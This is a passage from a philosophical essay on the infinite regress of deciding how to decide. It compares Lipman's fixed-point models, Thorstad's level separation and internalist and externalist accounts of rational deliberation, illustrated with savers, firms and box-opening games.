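Mongin replies that the economist has to be able to interpret those costs. Suppose the economist says that firms optimise up to level four. If he means that they go no further, they may be following a rule that they would reject if they optimised at level five, and he has no right to call them optimisers. If he means that they also optimise at level five and above without being aware of it, he needs to say what the costs at those levels are. Then the regress is part of his own theory, and he has to show that it converges.

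Conlisk had described the economist's predicament in similar terms in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). He writes *P* for a decision problem and *F*(*P*) for the same problem with the cost of solving it included. *F*(*F*(*P*)) then includes the cost of solving *F*(*P*), and so on. He sees no reason to think that such series often converge, or that the limit would describe a problem anyone faces. He advises economists to stop at *F*(*P*), the problem of how much to think as well as what to do, because *F*(*F*(*P*)) already seems too convoluted.

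Conlisk doesn't claim that this solves the regress. Like Lipman, he asks why someone who can't solve *P* perfectly should be able to solve *F*(*P*). People might adapt until they give their problems the right amount of thought, but this could work only if they faced a series of problems that all needed the same amount. He concludes that economists may have to defend stopping at *F*(*P*) as a matter of convenience. By Mongin's argument, economists who stop there give up the claim that the people in their models optimise at every level.

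The as-if economist has a better answer in the original example. He only wants to predict output, and the prediction is the same at every level: the firm will produce 10 at the low wage and 5 at the high one. He can't say which rule the firm uses, but he never claimed to. If the extra cost applies, he has to go up to level two to get the forecast right, and can stop there. If the costs keep alternating, he has no forecast, and Mongin is right that the problem lies in the theory and not in anyone's limited ability to reason.

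The economist could also compare whole deliberation policies, much as Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs. He wouldn't need to add up costs level by level, because a firm that does no level-five calculation pays nothing for one. Mongin's dilemma doesn't cover this option, since it rests on the assumption that an optimising firm must optimise at each level in turn. Lipman, who also treats the regress as the modeller's problem, reaches the opposite conclusion from Mongin by a different argument.

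### The burden of proof

Mongin says that he has an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that it works only if the burden of proof is on those who think that optimising is always rational. Putting the burden on them is reasonable, because their claim is general and a single clear exception would refute it. But the firm is not yet a clear exception. To make it one, Mongin would have to show either that a firm is irrational when its rules keep changing but its output doesn't, or that real costs make the output itself keep changing by amounts that matter.

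Mongin adds that even if he is right, economists could keep their optimising models because the models are general, elegant and mathematically simple, and resemble successful theories in physics. But economists would then have to stop treating these models as descriptions of what a reasonable person would do.

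## Replies that make the regress harmless

Mongin asks whether the advice settles as the levels go up. Lipman builds a similar series but asks whether the economist ever runs out of things to add, and he proves that this happens on fairly weak assumptions. He concludes that we can consistently describe an agent with limited rationality as choosing the best way to deliberate.

### A model with nothing left to add

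The economist's list starts with the two options from Lipman's example, $100 or *f*(1) dollars, where *f* is hard for the agent to compute. (With the prime number, *f*(1) is either 0 or 200.) He then adds the agent's ways of finding out what *f*(1) is, her ways of finding out how well those would work, and so on.

Let *U*(*O*) stand for everything she is unsure about when her options are *O*. Let *D* turn an uncertainty into the full list of things she could do in the face of it, including acting at once. The list is complete if

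*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)).

We list her options, then what she doesn't know about them, then everything she could do given that uncertainty, and we get back the list we started with. Mathematicians call such a list a fixed point because these steps leave it unchanged, just as sorting leaves a sorted list unchanged.

Lipman then assumes that the agent picks whatever on the list looks best to her, and that picking takes no effort, although evaluating the options does. Critics of optimisation would say that picking is a further decision that takes effort of its own, and Lipman rejects that premise. An agent who does no thinking takes the option that looks best at first sight, which may be to use a calculator before doing anything else.

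Lipman's series also differs from Mongin's. At each new level, Mongin's firm subtracts a new cost from the rules it already had, so their ranking can change. Lipman requires that adding options not change the agent's view of the old ones. In the two-box example, looking first is worth $14, and each level of calculation reduces that by $1. If the agent sees these values correctly, looking first stays best however many levels the economist adds.

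### Past every finite level

Lipman shows that the list is generally incomplete even when it includes a level for every whole number. At each of these levels the agent can ask only about the levels below, so she can't ask about the whole series at any of them.

Suppose she plans to do one computation about her uncertainty at the first level, then one about the second, and so on until she finds something useful. No finite level contains this plan, because the plan can continue past any of them. The same can be true of a plan with only two steps. She could start with a computation whose answer might be any whole number and then, if the answer is *n*, do a computation about her uncertainty at level *n*.

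The economist therefore has to add a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and so on. Mathematicians number these levels with the transfinite ordinals, which continue the count past all the whole numbers.

A simple case shows why the series can still end. Suppose that each computation has finitely many possible answers and concerns finitely many levels, and that every plan has a maximum number of steps. A plan then has finitely many branches, which together concern finitely many levels. One of these levels is the highest, so the plan already belongs to some finite level. Collecting all the finite levels together therefore adds no new plans. If plans can have infinitely many branches, Lipman continues the series to a level so high that no single plan has enough branches to reach it.

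Real people seem to fit the simple case. Someone who has to decide by a deadline and needs at least a second for each computation can do only finitely many. Lipman accepts this, but he thinks many problems have no obvious deadline and there is usually time for one more computation. In any case, the decider's completed list would still contain infinitely many options, since every finite level contributes some.

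The proof also needs a limit on what one computation can reveal. With ten possibilities, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no", so there are far more questions than possibilities. If the agent could ask every question and be unsure how much effort each would take, her options would always outnumber the uncertainties on any list, and the series would never end. Lipman caps the number of aspects of her uncertainty that one computation can draw on. The cap can be infinite, so he doesn't consider it very restrictive.

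### What looks best to her

Thorstad objects that models this far up the hierarchy have little to do with the problems bounded agents face. Lipman can reply that the agent doesn't need to know the model, since the economist builds it. But in the model she still has a view of every option, including plans for thinking about how to think about thinking that nobody has ever considered. Lipman takes these views as given, and he admits that his proof doesn't show how to construct the completed model.

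A more serious problem is that the option that looks best may be a bad one. In the prime number example, testing the number was worth up to $50 to the agent. Suppose she believes the test would take $60 worth of effort, when it would really take $5 worth. She expects testing to lose her $10, so she takes the $100, although testing would have left her $45 better off on average.

By Lipman's standard, she has chosen optimally, but she hasn't behaved optimally in the sense of following the best deliberation policy open to her. Lipman acknowledges that people's perceptions may be completely wrong, and he notes that we explain even the behaviour of lunatics by supposing that they do what seems best to them. His theorem shows that economists can combine limited rationality with optimal choice without contradicting themselves. But a critic can accept the theorem and still doubt that people deliberate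 well.

A complete list may also have no best option. If ever more elaborate ways of thinking look worth $14.50, $14.75, $14.875 and so on, each looks better than the last, so none looks best. Lipman puts almost no conditions on how the options look to the agent, so he can't rule this out. The lack of a best option matters little in practice, because she could pick an option whose apparent value is within a cent of $15. But it means that completing the model and finding a rational choice in it are separate tasks.

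### Using the first rule that works

Smith, who asked whether there is a regress problem at all, answers a related question in her work on moral uncertainty. A person can accept a moral principle without knowing which act it recommends, so Smith adds guides that are easier to use. She then adds rules for ranking the guides, in case the person doesn't know which guide to trust, then rules for ranking those rules, and so on without end. Roughly, the person should follow the lowest rule in the series that she can use.

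The same idea would help the saver. She can't tell which amount has the highest expected utility, and she can't decide between two rules of thumb, saving a tenth of her salary and saving a fifth. But she is confident that when two sensible rules conflict she should split the difference, so she saves 15%. There are higher rules, but she has no reason to consult them. On this view, she needs a higher rule only when the lower ones don't settle what to do, whereas the regress argument assumes that she needs one at every level.

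This reply works better for doubt than for the time and effort that deciding takes. The saver might be quite certain of a rule that takes her a weekend to apply. Smith also recognises that a person could be unsure at every level, and then no rule in the series would be usable.

Trammell (2021) shows that doubt at every level can be harmless. He considers people who are unsure which decision theory is correct, unsure how to weigh the theories, and so on. If they treat an act's value as a quantity, and certain other conditions hold, the regress converges to a precise value for each act in any finite set.

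Suppose the theories a person takes seriously value a bet at anything from $0 to $8. The rules for weighing those theories put it between $2 and $6, and the rules for weighing those rules put it between $3 and $5. If the range keeps halving, it closes in on $4, and she can treat the bet as worth $4 without being sure of any rule. Trammell can weaken his conditions if the series continues past the finite levels, as Lipman's does. But someone who can't work out the limit can't use it to decide, so the result is more useful to a theorist than to her.

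Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, starts instead from the fact that at any given moment the agent must either decide or deliberate further. A person who wonders whether to pick up a five-cent coin from the gutter, and who doubts every rule for deciding, will still pick it up, walk on or stand there thinking. She can't wait for the regress to finish, because waiting is one of her choices. Harris calls this solution "when forced, do your best". It explains why she can act without infinitely many rules, but she still needs some idea of what her best would be, and of when another minute of thought is worth more than five cents.

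### The bat and the ball

Thorstad thinks that some replies to the regress fail because they let an act inherit its rationality from the procedure that led to it, and let the procedure inherit its rationality from the thinking that selected it. He calls this the way of indirection and finds it in Simon's definition of procedural rationality and in Lipman. If the best option in Lipman's completed model is to choose a hotel by satisficing, on this approach it is rational to book whichever room satisficing yields.

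Thorstad's evidence against indirection is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many intelligent people answer 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. People seem to replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and subtract that from $1.10.

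Psychologists first thought that people who made this mistake weren't watching for errors. In later experiments, people took longer over the puzzle than over a version with no trap and felt less sure of their answers, which suggests that they noticed the risk. People also tend not to make the mistake when experimenters change the numbers, so they don't seem to trust quick answers indiscriminately.

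Checking every quick answer would be a mistake too. Suppose quick answers are right 95 times in 100, an error costs $1, and checking takes 10 cents' worth of effort. Checking then saves an average of 5 cents, which is less than the effort is worth. Someone who never checks is following the better policy, even though she will eventually make mistakes such as saying that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

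Thorstad concludes that the agent's control over her own thinking is rational, but that her quick reasoning and her answer are not. Supporters of indirection can't agree, because they must count the answer as rational if it results from rational control.

The supporter could reply that the answer is wrong but not irrational, like leaving an umbrella at home because of a good forecast that turned out to be mistaken. Thorstad points out that people who learn of such errors give them up and don't insist that they were rational. But people give up honest mistakes too, so this doesn't show that the answer is irrational. A better reason to call it irrational is that the puzzle contains everything needed to get it right, whereas thinking harder about the forecast would not have revealed that it was going to rain.

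### Settling for good enough

Thorstad also rejects the way of weakening, which lowers the standard of rationality so that an act only has to be good enough. This seems sensible for a shopper who would need half an hour to find the best vinegar on a shelf of fancy ones. But the philosopher Michael Slote, who defends the approach, also applies it to a woman selling her house. She could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but she doesn't ask for it because the lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity.

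The social theorist Jon Elster used this approach against the regress, holding that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad agrees that people should sometimes stop, but says that a solution to the regress has to argue for this. An act chosen without thought may not be satisfactory. Satisficing doesn't end deliberation either, because a satisficer needs a target and a search order, and people often think about both.

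### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own solution is level separation, which applies a maximising standard directly at every level. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and satisficing is a rational way to choose a hotel if no other way of choosing has a higher expected utility. The two judgements can differ because effort counts only when we judge the method. He adds that theorists should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they choose.

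On Thorstad's view, a finite agent can meet an endless series of demands if all but the first few are demands to do nothing. He suggests that any twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting, so the rational choice at that level is not to deliberate.

He also doubts that people face problems at such high levels, since they can respond to reasons at only the first few. Even at those levels, they may not need elaborate beliefs about their own minds. On one popular view, people control their thinking mainly by attending to feelings that arise as they think, such as a feeling that an answer is wrong.

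In the two-box example, someone who never looks in box B would gain a dollar on average by calculating whether to look, but would lose that dollar by also calculating whether to calculate. Calculating at that second level or any higher one is clearly not worthwhile. For someone who habitually looks in box B, even the first calculation wastes a dollar.

The levels are therefore less separate than the name suggests, because the value of thinking about a choice depends on what the agent would do without thinking. This doesn't restart the regress, because whether the never-looker should calculate depends on her habits at the level below, not on whether she made some higher choice rationally. But Thorstad has to say whether we should take her habits as given, since there is a point in her calculating if we suppose that she won't look, but not if we suppose that she will, as she should.

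### Rational thinking, irrational acts

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking takes more time and effort than it is worth. Thorstad removes the paradox by calling the deliberation rational and the act irrational. He applies this to a mother who is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she gives little thought to the long-term cost of a loan. She borrows too much, can't repay it, and loses the family's home. In his view, she divided her attention rationally but borrowed irrationally, and her family can blame her for the borrowing.

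Many people would say she did nothing irrational if she divided her attention as well as anyone could. Savage's example of a bet on a digit of pi makes the objection more precise. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that any wrong guess is irrational, however much work it would have taken to compute the digit. But we reach that conclusion if we judge the bet by everything the bettor's information implies.

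Thorstad could instead judge people by what they have worked out. But then the mother's loan may be rational, and so may the answer of 10 cents. Or he could judge them by what they could have worked out with reasonable effort. This seems the most sensible standard, but it makes the rationality of an act depend on how much effort thinking takes. Under level separation, that effort matters only when judging the method.

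Two years later, in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad addressed the wider question of how people with limited time and ability should inquire. He again separates levels. He explains in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024) that his account of inquiry includes no claims about which beliefs and preferences are rational, so someone could accept it and still hold that a person who inquired rationally has ended up with irrational beliefs.

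In a symposium on the book (Syndicate, *Symposium Introduction*), Jeremy Shipley discusses the tension between levels. His example is a magistrate faced with harmful hate speech, who can't both perform the best act and follow the best general principle. The person booking a hotel faces a similar conflict when satisficing is the best method but leads her to the wrong room. If she satisfices, her booking is irrational, and if she searches until she finds the best room, her method is irrational. Level separation describes this conflict clearly, but she still can't meet the standards of both levels.

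### When to stop

In the same symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding. Thorstad tries to show in the book that many ways of thinking that look biased are in fact rational. But if people must always inquire in the way that would do the most good, hardly anyone inquires rationally. Someone reading celebrity gossip, for example, should probably be finding out how to help others instead. Quanbeck would add less demanding kinds of rationality, such as being good at reaching one's own goals.

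According to Syndicate, Thorstad replies that a theory can be demanding because it requires sacrifices or because it is hard to tell what it requires. He accepts that his theory is demanding in the second way. When people have many options that are hard to assess, they will often fail to identify the ones they have most reason to choose. He thinks they can still often find good options, and that anyone who treats rationality as a matter of degree could call those options fairly rational. This restores some of the appeal of "good enough", although a better option would still be more rational.

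An agent who wants to know when to stop thinking has this difficulty. Thorstad's standard implies that she should stop when no further deliberation has a higher expected utility than stopping. To apply the standard directly, she would have to estimate the value of further deliberation, which is a problem for the next level. Thorstad can say that she doesn't have to apply it. She may stop at about the right time because she responds well to a feeling of doubt, just as the habitual looker does well without calculation. This is a good answer for people whose feelings are reliable, but it doesn't help someone who always feels certain too soon.

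### Acts, justifications and models

Lipman has the best reply to the regress of models, because he proves that the economist's list of options can be complete. Thorstad instead replaces the one all-inclusive problem with several smaller ones, which is enough to judge the saver's choices but not to predict them with a single model. Smith's series of rules gives people something to follow but doesn't describe their options, so it doesn't resolve this version of the regress.

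The regress of acts is easier to stop. An agent can choose what looks best at first sight, use a rule she is already sure of, or follow a habit when thinking isn't worthwhile. In each case she acts without first deciding how to decide. A critic could object only by insisting on the inheritance premise.

The regress of justifications is harder to answer. If the saver's choice looked best to her, we can ask why she should trust appearances, and Lipman doesn't try to answer. Her confidence in a rule would explain why she stopped looking for another, but it wouldn't show that the rule was good. Thorstad can say that her way of deliberating had the highest expected utility, whether or not she chose it rationally. But she may have no idea that it did, and this justifies her only if a justification can depend on facts she neither knows nor could discover by reflection.

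## Whether a rational procedure must be justified at every level

Externalists about procedures hold that an agent's way of deliberating can be rational because of facts she need not believe or be able to cite. An externalist could say, for example, that the saver's way of deciding is rational because it has the highest expected utility, whether or not she knows this. Internalists hold that a way of deliberating is rational only if the agent has a justification for it within her own perspective.

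### What the internalist demands

We can state the internalist's demand as a principle:

*It is rational for an agent to deliberate by method M only if she has a justification for using M, and that justification is itself justified.*

Suppose the saver sets aside a tenth of her salary because her rules of thumb have worked well before. She is relying on her memory, so she needs a justification for trusting it. Her bank statements may agree with it, but then she needs a justification for trusting her reading of the statements, and so on. The principle doesn't require her to have chosen her method by an earlier rational process. An internalist can therefore give up the inheritance premise and still face a regress.

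How hard it is to justify a procedure at every level depends on what it takes to have a justification. If an agent must have worked through each justification, the regress of acts returns. A more moderate internalist requires only that she be able to give each one when asked. On the least demanding view, her experience and beliefs must support her method, even if she couldn't say how.

People can have a justification they wouldn't give. *Infinitism And Epistemic Normativity* (Podlaskowski and Smith, 2011) describes David, who tells a colleague it won't rain and cites the online forecast. He has also looked at the sky. He is good at judging the weather but doesn't understand why, and he is too lazy to work out what his past successes show. Podlaskowski and Smith think looking at the sky helps to justify his belief, although he wouldn't cite it.

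People can also fail to use a good method that they could easily justify. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, describes Bob, who is stuck on a puzzle about fractions. Bob knows that it often helps to turn such puzzles into puzzles about pairs of whole numbers, and would say so if asked. But nobody asks, the idea doesn't occur to him, and he never solves the puzzle.

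### An endless supply of reasons

The epistemologist Peter Klein accepts that justification needs an endless chain of reasons. His view, called infinitism, is about beliefs, but we can apply it to methods. A proposition is justified for someone, on this view, if an endless chain of reasons for it, with no repetitions, is available to her, whether or not she has thought of them all. Klein compares available reasons to money in a bank account, which a person can withdraw even if she doesn't know it is there. To be justified in actually holding the belief, she has to trace the chain only as far as the context requires, and her justification is always provisional. If an adviser asks the saver why she trusts her rule of thumb, three reasons may be enough for that conversation.

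This answers the objection that a finite mind can't hold infinitely many reasons. Podlaskowski and Smith reply that a finite person can't have access to them all either. A reason can justify only at the right place in the chain, so to use a distant one she must first work through those before it. Long before she got there, she would guess or become bored, and she has no dispositions to do anything after her death. If justifying a belief requires access to the whole chain, nobody can justify one, and so nobody can have a duty to. They conclude that infinitism would make everyone blameless, whatever they believed. Klein can't answer by describing what a person would do with unlimited time and memory, because the problem arises for people who lack them.

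Klein's view also doesn't explain why it is right to stop after three reasons. "As far as the context requires" is a deliberation policy because it is a rule about when to stop thinking, so an internalist must ask what justifies it.

Perhaps the distant reasons hardly matter. Peijnenburg, in *Fading Foundations*, argues that when reasons only make a conclusion more probable, those further back in a chain matter less than those nearby. Suppose the saver's method is 90% likely to be good if her reason for it is sound and 30% likely if it isn't. If *p*₀ is the probability that the method is good and *p*₁ the probability that the reason is sound, then

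*p*₀ = 0.9*p*₁ + 0.3(1 − *p*₁) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*₁.

If each reason depends on the next in the same way, then after *n* steps

*p*₀ = 0.3(1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.6ⁿ*p*ₙ.

The last term contains everything she doesn't know about the reasons further back. After ten steps it is at most 0.006, so even knowing nothing about the tenth reason changes the answer by less than one percentage point. As the chain gets longer, the total approaches 0.75.

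This is a good reason not to worry about the tenth level, but it doesn't follow that the endless chain justifies her. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* examines examples of this kind by Peijnenburg and David Atkinson. It argues that no endless chain justifies the beliefs in them, given the grounds on which people would hold those beliefs. In the saver's case, the figures of 90% and 30% largely determine the result, and she must have got them somewhere. If they come from her record of past decisions, then that finite record justifies her method.

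### Default trust and mutual support

Another answer is that some methods need no justification unless there is a reason to doubt them. Until something goes wrong, the saver may trust her memory, simple arithmetic and her sense that a problem is finished. This is close to how people behave. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total normally pays it without asking how reliable double-checking is.

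It is difficult to say which methods deserve this trust. A man who uses his horoscope to decide how long to think may never have doubted it. If every undoubted method deserves trust, so does his. If a method deserves trust only when he has reason to think it reliable, he needs a justification after all and the regress continues. If the method must in fact be reliable, whatever he thinks of it, we have accepted externalism.

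An internalist could limit default trust to methods that nobody can avoid using. Any test of memory relies on memory, so perhaps we may trust memory without testing it. But we can easily avoid saving a tenth of our salaries or thinking for exactly an hour, so this answer covers very few of the policies that matter here.

Methods might instead justify one another. Russell and Subramanian mention that the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the idea of reaching an equilibrium among decision procedures. The saver's spreadsheet might give roughly the same answer as her rule of thumb, her adviser might approve of both, and her past experience might give her reason to trust the adviser. Because this support is mutual, it doesn't need to end at a final method. Here, as in Mongin's reflective coherence, we ask whether our methods still look good when we apply them to themselves.

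But bad methods can also agree with each other. One example is the agent who, when all the lids are loose, always takes box B without looking inside. Her records show that B brings in $12 on average when A would bring in $10. The records support her habit, but the habit determines what goes into them, and neither suggests that she could average $14 by looking first. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods would probably have disagreed had one of them been bad. Whether they would have disagreed is a fact about the methods, and if she has to establish it herself, she needs another method.

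### Starting in the right place

Weatherson argues that a mental act can be intelligent or stupid even if the person didn't choose to perform it, which some internalists would deny. His reason is that people make choices well or badly too. If we could assess only what people had chosen to do, we could assess a choice only if they had chosen to make it, and so on, which is Ryle's regress again. Weatherson is discussing skill, not the time and effort that thinking takes, but his argument applies to deliberation of any kind.

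He illustrates this with three chess players who make the same excellent move. The first notices a tempting reply and sees after careful thought that it fails. The second never notices it, and is stumped when her opponent plays it. The third begins her analysis by thinking about a recipe for rice pudding. The first player thought more intelligently than the others, although she didn't first choose to notice the reply.

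In another of his examples, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties he attends usually go badly. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will go well. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to consider an alien invasion. She can't have chosen her starting point by going through every possible complication, because there is no end to them. She also couldn't have begun by deciding where to begin, because she would then already have started thinking, from some other point.

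The philosopher Jason Stanley objects that calling a fact to mind is automatic, so it can go well or badly but can't be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson replies that forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic too, and we still blame people for it. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) argues that no regress argument succeeds against intellectualism, here roughly the view that skill is a matter of knowing facts. Weatherson needs more than the regress to reject intellectualism. He grants that knowledge of what is relevant might guide people even when they don't call it to mind, and relies on cases like Bob's to show that such knowledge isn't the same as skill.

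Whatever we conclude about intellectualism, an internalist can't reasonably require people to have gone through a justification for where their thinking starts, but could still require them to have one. Weatherson thinks that a skill is a disposition and that "dispositions stop regresses". If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, nothing further has to happen between the blow and the note. Similarly, the saver can stop because she feels she has thought enough, without deciding to act on that feeling. This explains how she stops but doesn't explain what makes it a good time to stop.

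### Standards that apply whether or not we accept them

Lin compares the regress of deciding how to decide with the regress of justifying beliefs. He concludes that a person must stop after finitely many steps, and that she can rationally do so once thinking further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions. Comparing more thought with acting at once would be a further step. The saver can skip that comparison if it is enough that more thought has no obvious advantage, though she may then stop a little too soon.

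Lin connects his solution with adaptive rationality, the view that a method is rational if it suits the environment where people use it. The standard Bayesian view instead requires a person's beliefs and desires to fit together. A person can check to some extent whether her beliefs are consistent, but she may not know whether her environment suits her method. Tarsney therefore counts Lin among the externalists.

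Tarsney's own externalism is the view that at least one rule of rationality applies to people whatever they believe about it. His regress comes from moral doubts, not from the time and effort that thinking takes, which he sets aside by considering agents who reason instantly and effortlessly. He acknowledges that one premise of his argument might fail for agents who need time or effort to deliberate.

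He extends the conclusion to ordinary people partly by arguing that as thinking takes less time and effort, our rational choices should approach those of someone whose thinking takes none. They might not if a different kind of rule applied to us. The argument is plausible for moral choices but less so for ways of deliberating, because an agent who thinks without time or effort doesn't need a policy about how long to think.

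Tarsney also argues from the fact that people make mistakes about what is rational, and this argument applies to deliberation too. Suppose a rule applies only to people who are at least 50% confident in what it requires. The saver is 47% confident that rationality requires her to build a spreadsheet. If she understands how such rules work, she can conclude with certainty that it doesn't, just because her confidence is below 50%. If believing that a method is rational were enough to make it so, she could never be wrong about it, and it would be hard to say what her belief was about.

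Tarsney thinks one belief-independent rule is enough. It is a version of the enkratic principle, which requires people to do what they believe they have most reason to do. His version covers uncertainty by requiring them to weight the strength of each possible reason by its probability. People must follow this rule even if they doubt it, but what it requires of them depends on their moral beliefs.

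Tarsney uses an example from Abelard Podgorski to show why moral beliefs should count. You can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Under one moral theory, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth −2. Under a rival theory, these values are reversed. The gamble is therefore worth −0.5 on average under either theory. But suppose you know the first theory is true if the first outcome will happen, and the rival is true if the second will. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, yet you would refuse it if you followed a rule that ignored your uncertainty about the theories.

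Tarsney's externalism is milder than the kind that judges a method by its actual merits, because his rule works from the agent's beliefs. The agent in Lipman's prime number example skips the test because she greatly overestimates the effort it would take. Her choice would be rational under a rule like Tarsney's, but an externalist who judges by the actual effort would say that testing was the better policy. Both standards stop the regress, because neither requires her to accept the standard or to calculate that she meets it.

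### Three agents with the same policy

A common objection to externalism is that it gives people credit for good luck. Suppose Lucy, Fay and Joan play the game with the boxes when 40% of the lids are screwed down. Each looks in box B if the lid is loose and takes B unopened if it isn't, so each averages $13.20, the most any policy we compared can earn.

Lucy cut her hand on a screwdriver as a child and has avoided them ever since. Fay used to open every box, but she kept losing time on the screws and gradually stopped. Joan learned the same way as Fay, but can also explain that knowing what is in B is worth $5, so it is worth paying $3 to look under a loose lid but not $8 to unscrew one.

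An externalist who looks only at payoffs must say that all three have equally good policies. But many people would hesitate to call Lucy's way of deciding rational, since her injury had nothing to do with boxes. An externalist could reply that her policy is excellent and that she deserves no credit for it, much as Thorstad judges an act separately from the deliberation that led to it. An internalist will answer that the question was whether Lucy is rational.

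The epistemologist Laurence BonJour gave a well-known version of the luck objection in 1980. His character Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that this belief is unjustified because its truth is an accident from Norman's own point of view.

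Suppose the saver has a gift like Norman's. Whenever she has to make a decision about money, she feels certain how long to think about it, and the feeling is always right. She has never used the gift before, so she has no record of its success. She now feels certain that she should spend 20 minutes thinking about her retirement savings, and she does.

The saver seems less unreasonable than Norman. People know that hunches about where the President is are usually worthless, and it is hard to set this aside even though BonJour says that Norman has no such evidence. Feelings about when to stop thinking are familiar and often useful, and few people can explain theirs. Norman could also have withheld belief. The saver has no such neutral option, because if she doesn't stop after 20 minutes she will go on thinking, and she has no better justification for that.

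Joan doesn't meet the internalist's full demand either. She can explain her policy by saying what it takes to open each kind of lid and that she learned this from experience. If we keep asking why she should trust her experience, she will soon have nothing to add. She can defend her policy for only a few more steps than Fay can, so if rationality requires justification at every level, Joan isn't rational.

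A different example raises doubts about agents who behave perfectly. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table that its programmers prepared. He thought the machine had no intelligence of its own. A similar table for deliberation could list how long an agent should think in every situation she might face, with one row for each situation. If a situation has ten features and each can take ten values, the table needs ten billion rows. An agent who used it could always think for the right length of time without any idea why it was right.

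| Agent | Best policy now | Adjusts if the prizes grow | Has the policy because it pays | Can defend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fay | Yes | Yes, after some losses | Yes | No |
| Joan | Yes | Yes, immediately | Yes | For a few steps |
| User of the table | Yes | Only if the table has the right rows | Depends on how the table came about | No |

Externalists could try to exclude lucky agents by adding a condition to their view, but the regress will return if that condition requires agents to justify their methods at every level.

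### Reliability when conditions change

Externalists might require a policy to work well in other conditions too. Like the agent who hated hunting for a screwdriver, Lucy would keep avoiding screwed-down lids even if the prizes became ten times larger. She would then lose $42 on 40% of occasions, an average of $16.80 per round.

Fay would do better if she sometimes checked whether avoiding the screws was still a good idea. Suppose she opens one in every 20 screwed-down lids. At the original prizes, each of these experiments loses her $3, which lowers her average by

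0.4 × 1/20 × 3 = $0.06.

While nothing changes, she earns six cents per round less than Lucy. In return, she will discover larger prizes before long. Whether the experiments are worthwhile depends on how likely the prizes are to change.

This condition adds little to externalism. If Fay experiments and Lucy doesn't, they never had quite the same policy, even if they had behaved alike until then. We can account for the difference by averaging each policy's results over a wider range of environments. No policy works in every environment, so we have to choose a range, but how well a policy does across that range is a fact about the policy. The regress would return only if Fay had to justify the range herself.

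Requiring reliability also does not rule out the cases that worry internalists most. Norman's clairvoyance could work perfectly in every condition, and a lookup table can handle any change it has a row for.

### Having the policy because it is good

Another possible condition is that the agent has her policy because it works. Fay meets it, since she would have kept opening every box if the screws hadn't taken her so much time. Lucy doesn't, because her accident would have put her off screwdrivers even if opening the lids had been profitable. If Lucy's mother had learned from playing with the boxes and brought her up to dislike screwdrivers, Lucy would meet the condition through her mother. The user of the table meets it if someone wrote the entries because they were correct, but not if a faulty printer happened to produce them.

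The agent needn't understand why her policy works. Weatherson makes a similar point about Ross and Rachel, economics students who both choose the right model to answer an exam question about the effects of an earthquake. The model assumes that everyone is perfectly rational. Rachel knows this is false but has sensible reasons for using the model anyway. Ross thinks the assumption is true and that the model would be useless if it weren't. Weatherson holds that Ross's belief in the model's relevance is more like a lucky guess than knowledge, but that Ross still shows skill in choosing the model. He admits the example isn't conclusive. It is at least plausible that Ross's training gave him a good method, and that his bad theory about the method doesn't make it worse.

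This condition excludes the luck in Lucy's case without asking anyone to justify anything. But someone could ask whether Fay also has her ability to learn from losses because it works. She probably does, since her ancestors needed it to survive. Natural selection gave her that ability, but it would fail the same test, because being good at producing learners is not why it exists. Applying the condition at every level brings back the inheritance premise in a causal form, and nobody could meet that requirement. So it is better to apply the condition only to the policy itself and accept that Fay is lucky to be able to learn.

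### Responding to reasons

The most promising condition is that an agent's policy must respond to the considerations that make the policy good. If someone gave the three agents a power tool that cut the cost of opening a screwed-down lid to $2, they would have a good reason to start opening those lids. Joan would start at once, and Fay would start when she learned from one of her experiments how quick the tool was. Lucy responds to screwdrivers rather than to the time they take, so she would refuse to touch the tool.

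Whether this condition restarts the regress depends on what responding to a reason involves. Some philosophers think Fay must recognise the shorter time as a reason to open the lid. But she could recognise reasons well or badly. If recognising a reason requires a further reason, which she must also recognise as a reason, the series never ends.

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that people must be able to respond to reasons without deliberating. Deliberation is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberation, each deliberation would require an earlier one. They conclude that more basic processes, which are neither deliberate nor voluntary, make it possible to deliberate for reasons. In a related argument, Railton claimed in 2009 that competent people often act fluently for good reasons without stopping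 to reflect on them.

*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* discusses the idea that we can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. The paper finds this promising but points out that it requires a reductive account of reasons for action, which explains what a reason is in other terms. This is a serious problem for philosophers who think no such account is possible. An optimising theory can easily provide one, on which a fact is a reason to open the lid if it raises the expected value of opening it. Fay then responds to the reason if the shorter time makes her more likely to open the lid, and if it does so because of what she gains. She needn't have the concept of a reason or any view about whether her response is good.

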